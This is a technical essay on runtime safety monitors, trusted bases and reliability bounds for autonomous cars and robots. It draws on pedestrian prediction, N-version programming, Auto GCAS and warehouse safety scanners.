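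A speed of 3 m/s is also an assumption about what the object is. A person can run faster than that, and an unclassified object might be a motorcycle. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses 2.8 m/s, a fast walk, to limit where a pedestrian could be. *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules* (Koschi, Pek and colleagues) uses 2 m/s, roughly the speed at which people switch from walking to running, and limits acceleration to 0.6 m/s². *Prediction Horizon Requirements for Automated Driving* (2024) sets up simulated crossings with a mean walking speed of 1.34 m/s, which many people exceed.

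These choices have a large effect on how fast a car can drive. If a person is a distance $g$ from the car's path and can move at up to $w$, the car will be at rest before the person reaches the path as long as

$$v \le \frac{bg}{w}.$$

For someone standing 2 m from the path, and ignoring delays, the limits are:

| Assumption about the person | Highest speed of the car |
|---|---|
| Can move at 3 m/s immediately | 18 km/h |
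| Can move at 2.8 m/s immediately | 19 km/h |
| Can move at 2 m/s immediately | 27 km/h |
| Moves at the mean walking speed of 1.34 m/s | 40 km/h |
| Starts from rest and accelerates at up to 0.6 m/s² | 70 km/h |

Koschi and colleagues tested their limits on recordings of 11 pedestrians tracked from a moving vehicle and 389 on a street in Zurich. Every recorded position was inside the predicted area. This is good evidence that the limits hold for people who are walking, but a child who starts to run can exceed both. A child who reaches 3 m/s after 1 s covers 4.5 m in 2 s, while the acceleration limit allows only 1.2 m. The system raises its limits only after it measures a higher speed or acceleration, when the child is already running.

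### Robots that freeze in crowds

If a mobile robot allows for every possible movement around it, its collision-avoidance software may find that every possible velocity could lead to a collision. The robot then stops or oscillates indefinitely, which *Frozone* (2020) describes as the "freezing robot problem".

Suppose a delivery robot needs one second to stop and people can move at 3 m/s. Anyone within 3 m of its stopping point could reach that point by the time the robot stops, so an area of about 28 m² has to be empty. *Frozone* aims to reduce freezing in crowds of up to one person per square metre, where that area would hold about 28 people. Even with one person per 10 m², it would hold about three. *L2B* (2020) likewise reports that above a certain level of congestion, a planner judges every way forward unsafe.

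*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) cites earlier work arguing that a robot can freeze in a crowd even when it knows everyone's exact trajectory, unless it also models how people and robots make room for each other. *L2B* lets the robot address the people around it to clear a path. Both approaches rely on people cooperating, which a worst-case guarantee cannot assume.

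Learned navigation can keep a robot moving, but the evidence for its safety is limited. According to *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026), many demonstrations in dense crowds test the robot only at densities covered by its training data, so it is unclear whether the robot would also succeed in denser crowds.

### Recovering speed with assumptions

A car can drive faster if its monitor assumes that people usually obey traffic rules. Koschi and colleagues calculate all the positions a pedestrian could reach within a given time (the reachable set), then remove those that the rules forbid. They assume, for example, that pedestrians stay off the road except at crossings where they have priority.

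When a pedestrian breaks a rule, the system stops assuming that the pedestrian will follow it. In one example, a pedestrian steps into the road at 1.4 m/s, and the system at first predicts that the person will stop near the edge. Half a second later, the pedestrian has taken another step, and the system predicts that the person will walk straight to the other side. When CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a software tool based on this approach, detects a violation, it similarly enlarges the area that the road user might occupy, which leaves the car less room to drive.

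By the time the system drops an assumption, the car may have no safe way left to avoid a collision. In a simulated scene, a pedestrian has already entered a crossing against a red light when a car approaches at 13.8 m/s. The car can avoid the pedestrian only by swerving into the next lane, which may be occupied. At 12.5 m/s, emergency braking would have been enough.

The rules also make the child at the roadside harder to handle. A monitor that allows for every movement does not have to identify the object as a child, but one that assumes pedestrians stay off the road needs some way to detect when that assumption is unsafe. Koschi and colleagues suggest that a "sophisticated intention prediction" could switch the assumption off for a child playing beside the road, but that prediction would then be part of the trusted base.

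Classifying pedestrians recovers speed in a similar way. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) sorts recorded pedestrians by behaviour and predicts each new pedestrian's movement only from recordings of the same kind. This makes the predicted areas smaller, but an area may be too small if the system misclassifies the pedestrian.

*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) extends the approach to vehicles and cyclists. It aims for legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident, much as in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Koschi and Althoff argue that a guarantee based on traffic law is better than none. That is a fair argument for a busy road, where the car may otherwise have to stop. But their method takes a map of the lanes and each road user's type, position and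 speed as inputs, so perception remains in the trusted base.

In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) use this kind of prediction in a safety layer that checks each planned path and keeps a fallback ready. In a press release from their university, TUM (2020), Althoff said that simulations of everyday traffic showed no loss of driving performance. If that result holds on real roads, a formal check need not make a car drive too cautiously. The result does not show that a monitor without the prediction's assumptions could perform as well.

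### A vehicle behind a van

Lidar can show which parts of the road are hidden behind a van, but not what is there. Koschi and Althoff handle this by adding phantom road users at the edge of the car's field of view:

1. They find every place where a lane, cycle path or pavement crosses that edge.
2. They discard the places from which nobody could affect the car's route.
3. At each remaining place, they add a phantom that could be moving at any permitted speed. A vehicle follows its lane, while a pedestrian may head in any direction.
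4. They predict where each phantom could go, as they do for visible road users.

The field of view has to be an area in which the car is guaranteed to detect everyone. A verified detector like the one in Perception Simplex could help provide that guarantee for obstacles above a minimum height.

Under worst-case assumptions, phantoms force the car to drive slowly. If the edge of a parked van is 1 m from the car's path and someone could run out at 3 m/s, the formula above limits the car to 2.5 m/s (9 km/h). On a street lined with parked vans, traffic would have to move this slowly the whole way. The car can drive faster if the monitor assumes that hidden pedestrians will stay off the road, but then the guarantee no longer covers a child who runs out from behind the van.

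### When a single network drives the car

An end-to-end system uses one neural network to turn sensor data directly into steering and braking commands, so it may have no list of obstacles or lane lines for a monitor to check. Vision-language-action models, which take images and instructions in words and output a robot's movements, pose the same problem. Gao and colleagues note that a robot's functions may all share one model or be divided between learned and engineered components.

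Jackson and colleagues call this an essential limitation of certified control, which assumes that a logical argument can justify the main controller's design. They defend the assumption on the grounds that end-to-end networks may behave unpredictably outside their training data. This defense does not help engineers who have to make such a network safe, though it is a good reason to be wary of one.

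Perception Simplex has a related problem because its monitor needs the main controller's list of obstacles. Some end-to-end networks, such as TransFuser++, do output one, but the part of the network that chooses the path may not use it. A correct list is therefore weaker evidence that the car will avoid the obstacles.

One reply is that a monitor can ignore the network's reasoning and use its own lidar data to check whether the proposed path leaves the car room to stop. Without a list to compare, though, it has to be the stricter kind of monitor described earlier, which also stops for obstacles the car could have steered around.

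Barak Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, argues for an independent check of this kind between any black-box model and the machine it controls. His example is a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s with a reaction delay of 0.25 s, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a safety margin of 0.2 m. It needs

$$1.2 \times 0.25 + \frac{1.2^2}{2 \times 1.6} + 0.2 = 0.95 \text{ m}$$

to stop. If something blocks its view so that it can rely on only 0.8 m of clear space, the check should refuse the motion, however confident the model is. A filter for harmful instructions would not help, because "move to the target pallet" is a harmless request. A low-level controller would not help either if it used an outdated map.

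Or also points out that a control barrier function cannot check whether an action makes sense for the task. He proposes a separate check for this, and another that uses evidence such as sensor health and signs of unfamiliar data to assess the estimate of the robot's surroundings. His framework comes from a literature review, and he runs a technology company, so it still needs independent tests. It also leaves open how to verify a check on the meaning of a scene, which is the hardest part.

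Another reply is to require an explanation that the monitor can check. The explanation only has to contain enough evidence that the action is safe, not describe how the network reached its decision. A separate program could select lidar points for the path the network proposes, and the monitor could check them as usual. For solid objects, end-to-end learning is therefore much less of an obstacle to certified control than Jackson and colleagues suggest.

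The objection is stronger for dangers that depend on meaning. If a network misreads a traffic light as green, its statement that the light is green will also be wrong. Jackson and colleagues describe "reasonableness monitors", which reject nonsensical results such as a mailbox crossing the street. A green light is never nonsensical, so this check would not catch the error. Jackson and colleagues also suggest that a network could present the part of the image that led to its answer. A simple program might recognise a green disc in those pixels, but it could not interpret a police officer's gesture.

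Jackson and colleagues argue that a detection method is open to some doubt if nobody can turn it into a certificate. But people can usually tell a paper bag from a rock without being able to prove it, and a network might learn to do so too. Such a judgement can be right without a certificate, although a safety case that relied on it would have to depend on tests.

For red lights, it may be easier to give the monitor a different kind of evidence. A traffic light could broadcast its colour in a signed radio message, which the monitor could check without a camera. The trusted base would then also include the transmitter, its signing key and the map that links each light to a lane.

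## What must still be trusted, and how much confidence does that give?

The trusted base still contains many parts after learned perception is removed. Jackson and colleagues keep the monitor, the sensors, the low-level controller and the actuators in it. It also has to include the computer that runs the monitor, the clocks, the fallback and some assumptions about the road, because the failure of any of these can cause a collision even if the monitor's code is correct.

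The table gives one such fault for each part. The car is travelling at 15 m/s, and the monitor assumes the car can brake at 7.5 m/s² and stop in 15 m.

| Trusted part | A fault that defeats a correct monitor |
|---|---|
| Lidar | A very dark truck absorbs the laser pulses, so a monitor that looks for obstacles finds none. |
| Mounting and calibration | A loose bracket tilts the lidar up by 2°. A beam that should pass 0.2 m above the road at 20 m passes 0.9 m above it, over the back of a low car. |
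| Clocks | The monitor accepts a scan that is one second old. The scan shows the truck 29 m away, but it is now 14 m away. |
| Processor and operating system | Another program delays the monitor by half a second, and the car travels 7.5 m before it starts to brake. |
| Monitor's specification | The code does what the specification requires, but the specification accepts a certificate with no lidar points. |
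| Low-level controller | It turns a command for full braking into half braking, so the car needs 30 m to stop. |
| Brakes | Worn brakes deliver only 5 m/s², so the car needs 22.5 m. |
| Fallback | The car stops as commanded, on a railway crossing. |
| Assumptions about the world | Ice limits braking to 1.5 m/s², so the car needs 75 m. |

Engineers can add checks for some of these faults, but the checks rely on assumptions too. For example, the lowest beam of a lidar mounted 2 m above a flat road might reach the road at 6.7 m. If the lidar tilts up by 2°, that distance grows to about 7.7 m, which a monitor could easily detect. But the distance also grows when the road ahead slopes downhill, so the monitor would have to stop the vehicle at the top of hills or tolerate some tilt.

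The software that cleans up a sensor's readings is easy to overlook. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) give the example of a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for discarding brief false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Airbus runs differently designed programs side by side in parts of its flight controls, and those parts have apparently had no critical failure, but this algorithm had no such backup. The lidar software that turns pulse timings into distances could also be a single point of failure.

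### Interference with the lidar

Attackers can also cause sensor faults. Bansal and colleagues cite four studies of lidar spoofing, in which an attacker feeds the sensor false signals, but their guarantee does not cover such attacks.

The two main designs are vulnerable to different attacks. Perception Simplex brakes for the obstacles it finds, so the danger is an attack that hides a real obstacle. A certificate must contain points from beyond the stopping distance, which makes it vulnerable to an attack that adds distant points when a truck is actually in the way. Signatures do not prevent the second attack, because the lidar signs whatever it measures, including measurements caused by a false signal.

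A defence therefore has to work inside the lidar or use other evidence. A lidar can vary its pulses unpredictably, which makes it harder to pass off a false signal as a reflection. A monitor can also compare the lidar with a different kind of sensor, such as radar, so that an attacker has to deceive both consistently. This adds the second sensor and the comparison to the trusted base, and the car will sometimes stop because the sensors disagree even without an attack. Bansal and colleagues expect that verifiable algorithms for other sensors would let them relax their assumptions, but leave this for future work.

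### When stopping is not enough

In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person under the wheels of a self-driving car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car stopped, but then moved again to pull over and dragged the pedestrian several yards. Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, although Bloomfield and Rushby think its poor initial response to the incident probably contributed.

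The car's brakes worked, and stopping was the right thing to do. The harm from the dragging came when the car moved again. A monitor that checked only for obstacles ahead would probably have allowed that movement, because the danger was underneath the car, outside the view of a lidar on the roof. A fallback of "brake to a stop" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies when the car may move again.

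One solution is for the car to stay still after any contact until something outside the main controller gives it permission to move. The trusted base would then include a contact sensor and whoever or whatever gives the permission. But a car that stays still can be dangerous too, for example if it blocks an ambulance. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that the City of San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders.

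Aircraft have a harder problem because they cannot stop. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes two systems that each ran a pair of programs and compared the results. On Swedish railways, a disagreement turned the signals red. On the Airbus A310, where the programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, a large enough disagreement disconnected the system after a set delay, and the crew could continue the flight and land using backup procedures. This fallback is safe because the aircraft can do without that one function for a while. But an aircraft always needs flight control, so the fallback for flight control has to be another controller that can fly the aircraft, and that controller and its sensors belong to the trusted base.

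Shutting down can itself cause a failure. Jackson and colleagues point out that the immediate cause of the Ariane 5 rocket disaster was a software error that made the inertial guidance system shut down, though they add that nobody can be certain the flight would have succeeded if the system had ignored the error. Still, the example shows why engineers have to ask what the machine will do after a check fails, as well as whether the check is correct.

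### When the main controller stops mattering

Wan and colleagues state precisely when a machine's safety is independent of the component that proposes its actions. In their model, the monitor computes a set of approved actions at each step. The machine carries out the main controller's proposed action if it is in this set, and otherwise switches to the fallback. An action counts as safe only if it keeps the machine within its safety rules and leaves the fallback usable.

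Their theorem has three main conditions:

- The controller has no route to the actuators except through the monitor.
- Engineers have certified in advance that the machine stays safe as long as it carries out only safe actions or uses the fallback. The probability that this certification fails is at most $\eta$.
- At each step $t$, the probability that the approved set contains an unsafe action is at most $\alpha_t$.

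Over $T$ steps, the probability of breaking the safety rules is then

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t + \eta.$$

If the certification holds and no approved set ever contains an unsafe action, then whatever the controller proposes, the machine either carries out a safe action or switches to a fallback that works. A violation therefore requires the certification to fail or at least one approved set to contain an unsafe action. The probability of a violation is at most the sum of the probabilities of these failures.

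The formula does not refer to the controller, so the bound holds even if the controller has access to the true state of the world and chooses actions to cause an accident, or if engineers replace it mid-journey. A worse controller makes the machine use its fallback more often, but does not weaken the guarantee.

The guarantee fails if any command can bypass the monitor. For example, if the monitor can apply the brakes but the main controller steers unchecked, the car could swerve into a truck in the next lane. Steering also matters during the fallback, because a car braking on a bend still has to follow the road.

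The approved set must also contain only safe actions, whatever information the controller provides. Wan and colleagues describe a monitor that skips its check when the controller reports high confidence, which lets a faulty controller approve its own actions. Certified control can meet this condition even though the controller supplies the certificate, but only if the check rejects every certificate for an unsafe action. The published lidar check does not meet it, because it would accept a certificate containing no lidar points.

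Perception Simplex does not meet the condition for collisions in general, because its monitor does not stop the planner from driving into an obstacle that the main controller has reported. Engineers therefore could not swap in an arbitrary planner and keep the car safe.

The theorem also assumes a single monitor between the controller and the actuators. Wan and colleagues say the calculation would have to be redone for a machine with several monitors on separate channels, such as a car with one monitor for its brakes and another for its steering.

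### How small errors add up

A bound that adds up the risk from every step can grow quickly. A monitor that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If each approved set has a one-in-a-million chance of containing an unsafe action, the chance that at least one set in that hour contains an unsafe action is at most 3.6%.

Wan and colleagues avoid this by confining chance to the estimate of the machine's surroundings. The monitor keeps a range of possible states, such as a truck between 25 and 35 m away, and approves only actions that are safe in all of them. The check is a fixed calculation. If the range contains the true state throughout the journey with probability at least $1-\Gamma$, the bound becomes $\Gamma + \eta$, however many decisions the monitor makes.

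But $\Gamma$ has to cover every quantity at every moment, which is much harder than giving each estimate its own 95% range. If 13 independent estimates each have a 95% chance of being in range, the chance that all 13 are in range at one moment is $0.95^{13}$, or about 51%.

The range must also be reliable whatever the controller does. Wan and colleagues warn that calibrating it on journeys driven by one controller does not show this, because a new controller may take the car into different situations. So engineers who use a calibrated learned detector in the monitor may need new evidence each time they retrain the planner. A fixed limit on the lidar's measurement error avoids the problem, provided the limit holds in all the conditions the car meets.

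### Trying until something passes

Instead of working out an approved set, a monitor can test each proposal separately. Suppose the test wrongly passes an unsafe action 5% of the time. That sounds like a 5% risk, but a controller can keep making proposals until one passes. If every proposal is unsafe and the test errors are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ proposals passes is

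$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k.$$

This is 40% for 10 proposals and 92% for 50. The controller does not have to be malicious, because many planners generate a batch of options and use the first or best one that passes, most often when a situation is difficult.

The 40% figure assumes that errors are independent. If all ten tests rely on the same wrong distance to the truck, they may pass or fail together, in which case the risk stays at 5%. In the worst case, each proposal gets through in different circumstances, so the risks add up to 50% for ten proposals and 100% for twenty. The error rate for single proposals is therefore not enough to calculate the risk from the whole system.

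A designer could limit the controller to ten proposals and cut the test's error rate tenfold, to 0.5%. The total risk would then be at most 5%, but the stricter test would also reject more safe actions. Working out the approved set first is better, because an action outside the set stays outside however many times the controller proposes it.

Synergistic Simplex asks its planner for a new plan after rejecting one. If the monitor checks both plans against the same fixed limits, the second attempt adds no risk. But if it takes a new lidar scan before each attempt, the measurement errors may change, giving an unsafe plan another chance to pass because of an error. The limits then have to allow for the largest error across all the scans.

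### Programs that fail together

One way to gain confidence in the trusted base is to build parts of it twice. As with two obstacle detectors, we can multiply their failure rates only if the two versions fail independently. Engineers once hoped to get this independence by having separate teams write programs from the same specification and comparing the results, a method called N-version programming.

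Knight and Leveson tested the idea in an experiment published in 1986. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared their results with those of another program that had already been run on several million tests.

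Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together in two of the tests.

Programs from different universities also failed on the same tests. One program from Virginia failed 323 of the million tests, and one from Irvine failed all 323 of those. The Irvine program failed 936 tests in total, so we would expect less than one shared failure by chance.

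Some of the shared faults were mistakes that different people naturally make. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot the 180° case. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds the numbers.

The experiment covered only one task, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and the programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. But the original paper concluded only that engineers cannot assume that versions fail independently, not that multiple versions are useless. Littlewood and Rushby agree that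 the average benefit of multiple versions can be considerable, but say that this does not help to assess any particular system.

Programs can fail on the same demands even if the teams that wrote them had no contact. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and each program fails on 10% of hard demands and never on easy ones. Each program then fails once in 1,000 demands. But both fail on $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$ of demands, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

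Learned perception systems may have the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any training set would have included a pedestrian being thrown under a car's wheels. If none did, two networks trained on different data could both fail in that situation.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the low failure rates life-critical software needs, experiments cannot justify the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. N-version programming is nevertheless attracting interest again. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have started experimenting with many versions of the same one. If a single model writes all the versions, there is even less reason to expect independent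 faults.

### One complex channel and one simple one

Littlewood and Rushby found a case where multiplying probabilities for the two channels is justified. One channel must be so simple that it may have no faults, and designers already want a monitor to be that simple.

One example is the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK. The primary system is software with about 100,000 lines of code, and it was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000, where a demand is a time when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is much simpler and uses hard-wired circuits. Either system can shut down the reactor on its own.

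Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Channel B is perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long it operates. Let $p_A$ be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and $p_B$ the probability that B is not perfect. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(\text{A fails and B is imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B.$$

The inequality holds because a perfect B never fails. It also assumes, very cautiously, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

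The multiplication works because whether B has a fault is settled before any demand arrives. If assessors already know $p_A$ and $p_B$, learning that B has a fault does not tell them whether A will fail on this demand. Hard demands therefore do not invalidate the calculation the way they do for two complex programs.

For example, suppose A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B has a fault. The probability that both fail is then at most $0.001 \times 0.01$, or one in 100,000.

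In practice, assessors do not know $p_A$ and $p_B$, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessors may suspect that B's developers misunderstood it too. Suppose they think it equally likely that the requirements are well understood, with $p_A = 0.0002$ and $p_B = 0.002$, or badly understood, with $p_A = 0.0018$ and $p_B = 0.018$. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, and their product is 1 in 100,000, but the average of the products is 1.64 in 100,000.

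Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term $C$ for causes that could defeat both channels, such as a shared sensor or a mistaken requirement. The bound becomes approximately

$$C + p_A \times p_B.$$

$C = 10^{-5}$ is a suggested cautious value for a system whose channels share almost nothing. UK nuclear assessors use the same figure as the lowest probability of common-cause failure that a designer may claim.

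### What the bound means for a car

For a car, a demand could be an occasion when it must brake to avoid an obstacle. Channel A is the main controller, and channel B is the monitor. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has established them for a real car.

| Main controller fails ($p_A$) | Chance that the monitor is flawed ($p_B$) | Common causes ($C$) | Bound on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
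| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,100 |
| Unknown, so taken as 1 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |

With $C$ at 1 in 100,000, a tenfold improvement in confidence in the monitor reduces the bound by less than half. If the common causes are ten times as likely, they account for most of the risk. A car is more exposed to common causes than Sizewell B because its two channels usually share the lidar, the brakes and the road. A monitor is also perfect only within its assumptions, so $C$ must include the chance of meeting undetected fog or an obstacle below the guaranteed height. After a certain point, giving the monitor a separate sensor may improve safety more than a better proof of its code.

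The last row shows a limit of the trusted base argument. The car's safety is independent of the main controller only if the monitor is perfect. If there is a 1% chance that the monitor is flawed and no evidence about the controller, the bound is no better than 1%. Evidence that the controller fails only once in 1,000 demands improves the bound to 1 in 50,000. So engineers still need to test the untrusted controller and renew this evidence when it changes.

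The bound covers only failures to brake. Adding a channel that can stop the car reduces those failures but may cause more unnecessary stops, which Littlewood and Rushby analyse separately.

The benefit also depends on whether the simple channel can plausibly be perfect. A short geometric program can, but a neural network that misses one truck in 10,000 is certainly imperfect, so $p_B$ is 1. Using two learned channels therefore brings back the problem of shared failures. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the analysis to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, but the simple channel must still meet a much stricter requirement than ordinary reliability.

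### Where the confidence comes from

Testing can give an estimate of $p_A$. Littlewood and Rushby consider random tests practical for failure rates down to about one in 10,000, as long as each kind of test case comes up as often as it does in real use and the testers can reliably recognise a wrong result.

No test measures $p_B$ directly, so assessors have to judge it from the specification, the proofs and the tests. Littlewood and Rushby suggest thinking of the monitor as one program drawn at random from all those that the same task and development process could have produced, with $p_B$ as the proportion of those programs that contain a fault. A single failure disproves the claim that the monitor is perfect, and the developers then have to replace the whole channel.

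A proof does not reduce $p_B$ to zero, because the specification may be wrong, as it was for the lidar monitor that accepts an empty certificate. One example is not enough to estimate how often such errors occur, but it is a reason to be wary of very small values of $p_B$, even for short programs.

Prior confidence in a simple part makes testing it more informative. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a system that has run for $n$ hours without a failure has only about a 50% chance of running for another $n$ hours without one, if nothing else is known about it. But if assessors were already 95% confident that the system has no critical faults, it is likely to run for another $10n$ hours without a failure.

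Developers can also build confidence in stages. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a new system that needs to run for a total of $10^5$ hours in its first year. With the same prior confidence, $10^4$ hours of testing would be enough to begin. A successful first year would then support running more vehicles in the second.

This method suits a monitor that engineers can analyse and then leave unchanged. Bloomfield and Rushby think that learned components may not qualify, because the usual assurance methods cannot supply the prior confidence. Jackson and colleagues add that changing the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier driving, so a learned detector that engineers retrain every few months would lose that evidence each time.

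## What do systems in use show?

The F-16 fighter has a monitor that takes control from the pilot to prevent a crash. The monitor does not need learned perception because it has to avoid the ground, which does not move and can be mapped before the flight.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious after a hard turn. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) came out of nearly three decades of research by the laboratory, NASA and Lockheed Martin, according to the company's *Auto GCAS*.

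The system stores a terrain map and gets the aircraft's position, speed and attitude from the navigation equipment. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover immediately, by rolling upright and then pulling up at about 5 g. It compares that path with the highest mapped ground nearby, allowing for errors in the map and the navigation. The pilot keeps control until the path no longer clears the ground by a safe margin, and then the system flies the recovery itself. The system is in effect calculating the boundary of the Simplex recovery region during the flight.

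The prediction matters because the height needed for a recovery varies enormously. For an aircraft diving at an angle $\gamma$ and a constant speed $V$, a pull-up at $n$ times gravity uses up a height of

$$\Delta h = \frac{V^2}{g}\ln\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}.$$

Fighter Sweep describes a save in which the recovery began at 8,760 ft and 652 knots. If the dive angle was 50°, a 5 g pull-up at that speed would use about 980 m (3,200 ft) of altitude, and the aircraft would lose another 257 m for every second it spent rolling upright first. A monitor that pulled up below a fixed height would act too late in that dive, unless the height were set so high that it made ordinary low flying impossible.

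The designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not impede, avoid collisions". First, the system must not cause a crash, so it should not intervene if its own data are bad. Second, it must not interfere with what the pilot is deliberately doing. Preventing collisions comes third. Putting non-interference ahead of collision avoidance makes sense with a pilot on board, since a pilot who kept getting needless pull-ups would stop using the system. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can also override it.

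Auto GCAS, unlike automatic emergency braking, can wait before acting because the map shows a mountain long before the last moment a pull-up would still work.

Auto GCAS protects only against what is on its map, so it cannot avoid another aircraft or a newly built mast, and it must not intervene during landings. Its trusted base is not especially small, since it includes the map, the navigation, the model of how the aircraft flies, the flight computer and the control surfaces. Lockheed Martin, as quoted in MobyGeek's *Pilots Passed Out Mid-Flight, AI Software Got The Aircraft Back Up Automatically*, describes a set of complex decision-making algorithms. Auto GCAS is good evidence that a monitor can work without learned perception, but weaker evidence that it can be simple.

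Testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those pull-ups had been a random sample of real emergencies, we could be 99% confident that the system fails less than once in about 360 pull-ups. AFRL expects the system to prevent 98% of crashes into the ground, and credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

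The individual saves are convincing because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has little chance of recovering in time. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, for example, that in May 2016 the system rolled an F-16 upright after its pilot had passed out. But calculating a failure rate requires counting both the saves and the times the system should have acted and did not. The number of needless pull-ups would show how tolerant it is. The test squadron was still testing fixes for problems found in service.

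### Warehouse robots and the safety scanner

A warehouse robot can use navigation software of any complexity because a separate safety laser scanner stops the robot when something enters the area in front of it. The scanner sweeps a beam through a horizontal plane near the floor, and engineers define the area that must stay empty, called the protective field. If anything enters this field, the scanner switches off a pair of output signals without identifying the object, and a safety circuit brakes the robot. The navigation software cannot override the braking.

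Machinery standards treat the size of the field as a calculation. ISO 13855, which covers the positioning of safeguards around machines, starts from

$$S = KT + C,$$

where $K$ is how fast a person approaches, usually 1.6 m/s for walking, $T$ is the time the machine takes to stop, and $C$ is an extra distance for how far someone could reach before the sensor detects them. The industrial robot standard, ISO 10218-2, in its 2025 edition, also adds the distance the robot itself travels. For a robot moving at $v$, with a reaction delay $t$ and deceleration $b$, the separation distance is

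$$S = K\left(t + \frac{v}{b}\right) + vt + \frac{v^2}{2b} + C,$$

if $C$ also includes the allowance for measurement errors.

If a robot moves at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 1.5 m/s², a person walking towards it covers 2.08 m before it stops. The robot covers 0.45 m during the reaction time and 0.75 m while braking. Adding $C = 0.3$ m gives a total of 3.58 m. If the protective field is only 3 m long, the robot has to slow to about 1.25 m/s (4.5 km/h), an ordinary walking pace.

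If the person stands still, $K$ is zero and the same field allows 2.4 m/s. Designers of mobile robots commonly size the field this way, to cover only the robot's stopping distance. Assuming a stationary person nearly doubles the allowed speed, but someone approaching the robot would walk about 3 m while it stopped, so the two could still collide.

The trusted base includes the scanner, its field settings, the brakes and the floor's grip. It also includes whatever measures the robot's speed, because many robots switch to a longer field at higher speeds. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks (2023), generally requires the functions that detect people to reach performance level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Makers also specify the darkest surface the scanner will detect, typically one that reflects as little as 1.8% of the light. Makers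 of ordinary car lidars rarely give such a guarantee.

In exchange, the robot is slow and stops for loose cardboard. It also has a large blind spot, because a scanner 20 cm above the floor detects ankles and table legs but not the tabletop or the raised forks of a forklift. A robot with a tall load therefore needs other sensors.

Warehouse operators do not usually publish collisions per hour of driving, so confidence in these robots comes mainly from the component ratings and the tests in the standards. The method is also hard to extend to faster vehicles. A car at 15 m/s with the same delay and allowance, braking at 7.5 m/s², would need a protective field of about 23 m, but safety scanners typically protect less than 10 m.

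### Cars with a second channel

Several developers say they run a second safety channel beside their main driving software, though it is usually not a small trusted base.

Mobileye describes two perception subsystems for its driverless system, one that uses cameras and one that uses radar and lidar. Each is meant to support safe driving alone, with the RSS rules limiting what the planner may do. In January 2026, Nvidia presented the software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which still needs a driver who watches the road, as an end-to-end network with a conventional, rule-based driving system running in parallel. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes a collision avoidance system that checks the car's path using different algorithms from the main software. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes a backup that can brake if the main system misses an obstacle, and a layer that checks the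 paths its learned planner generates.

These descriptions all come from the companies themselves. They make it plausible that the second channel prevents some crashes, but calling it a trusted base requires evidence that it is enough to ensure safety even when the main software does the worst possible thing. Getting that evidence would require a detectability model like the one for Perception Simplex, or tests in which independent engineers deliberately break the main software. Mobileye's design also depends on its two learned subsystems failing independently.

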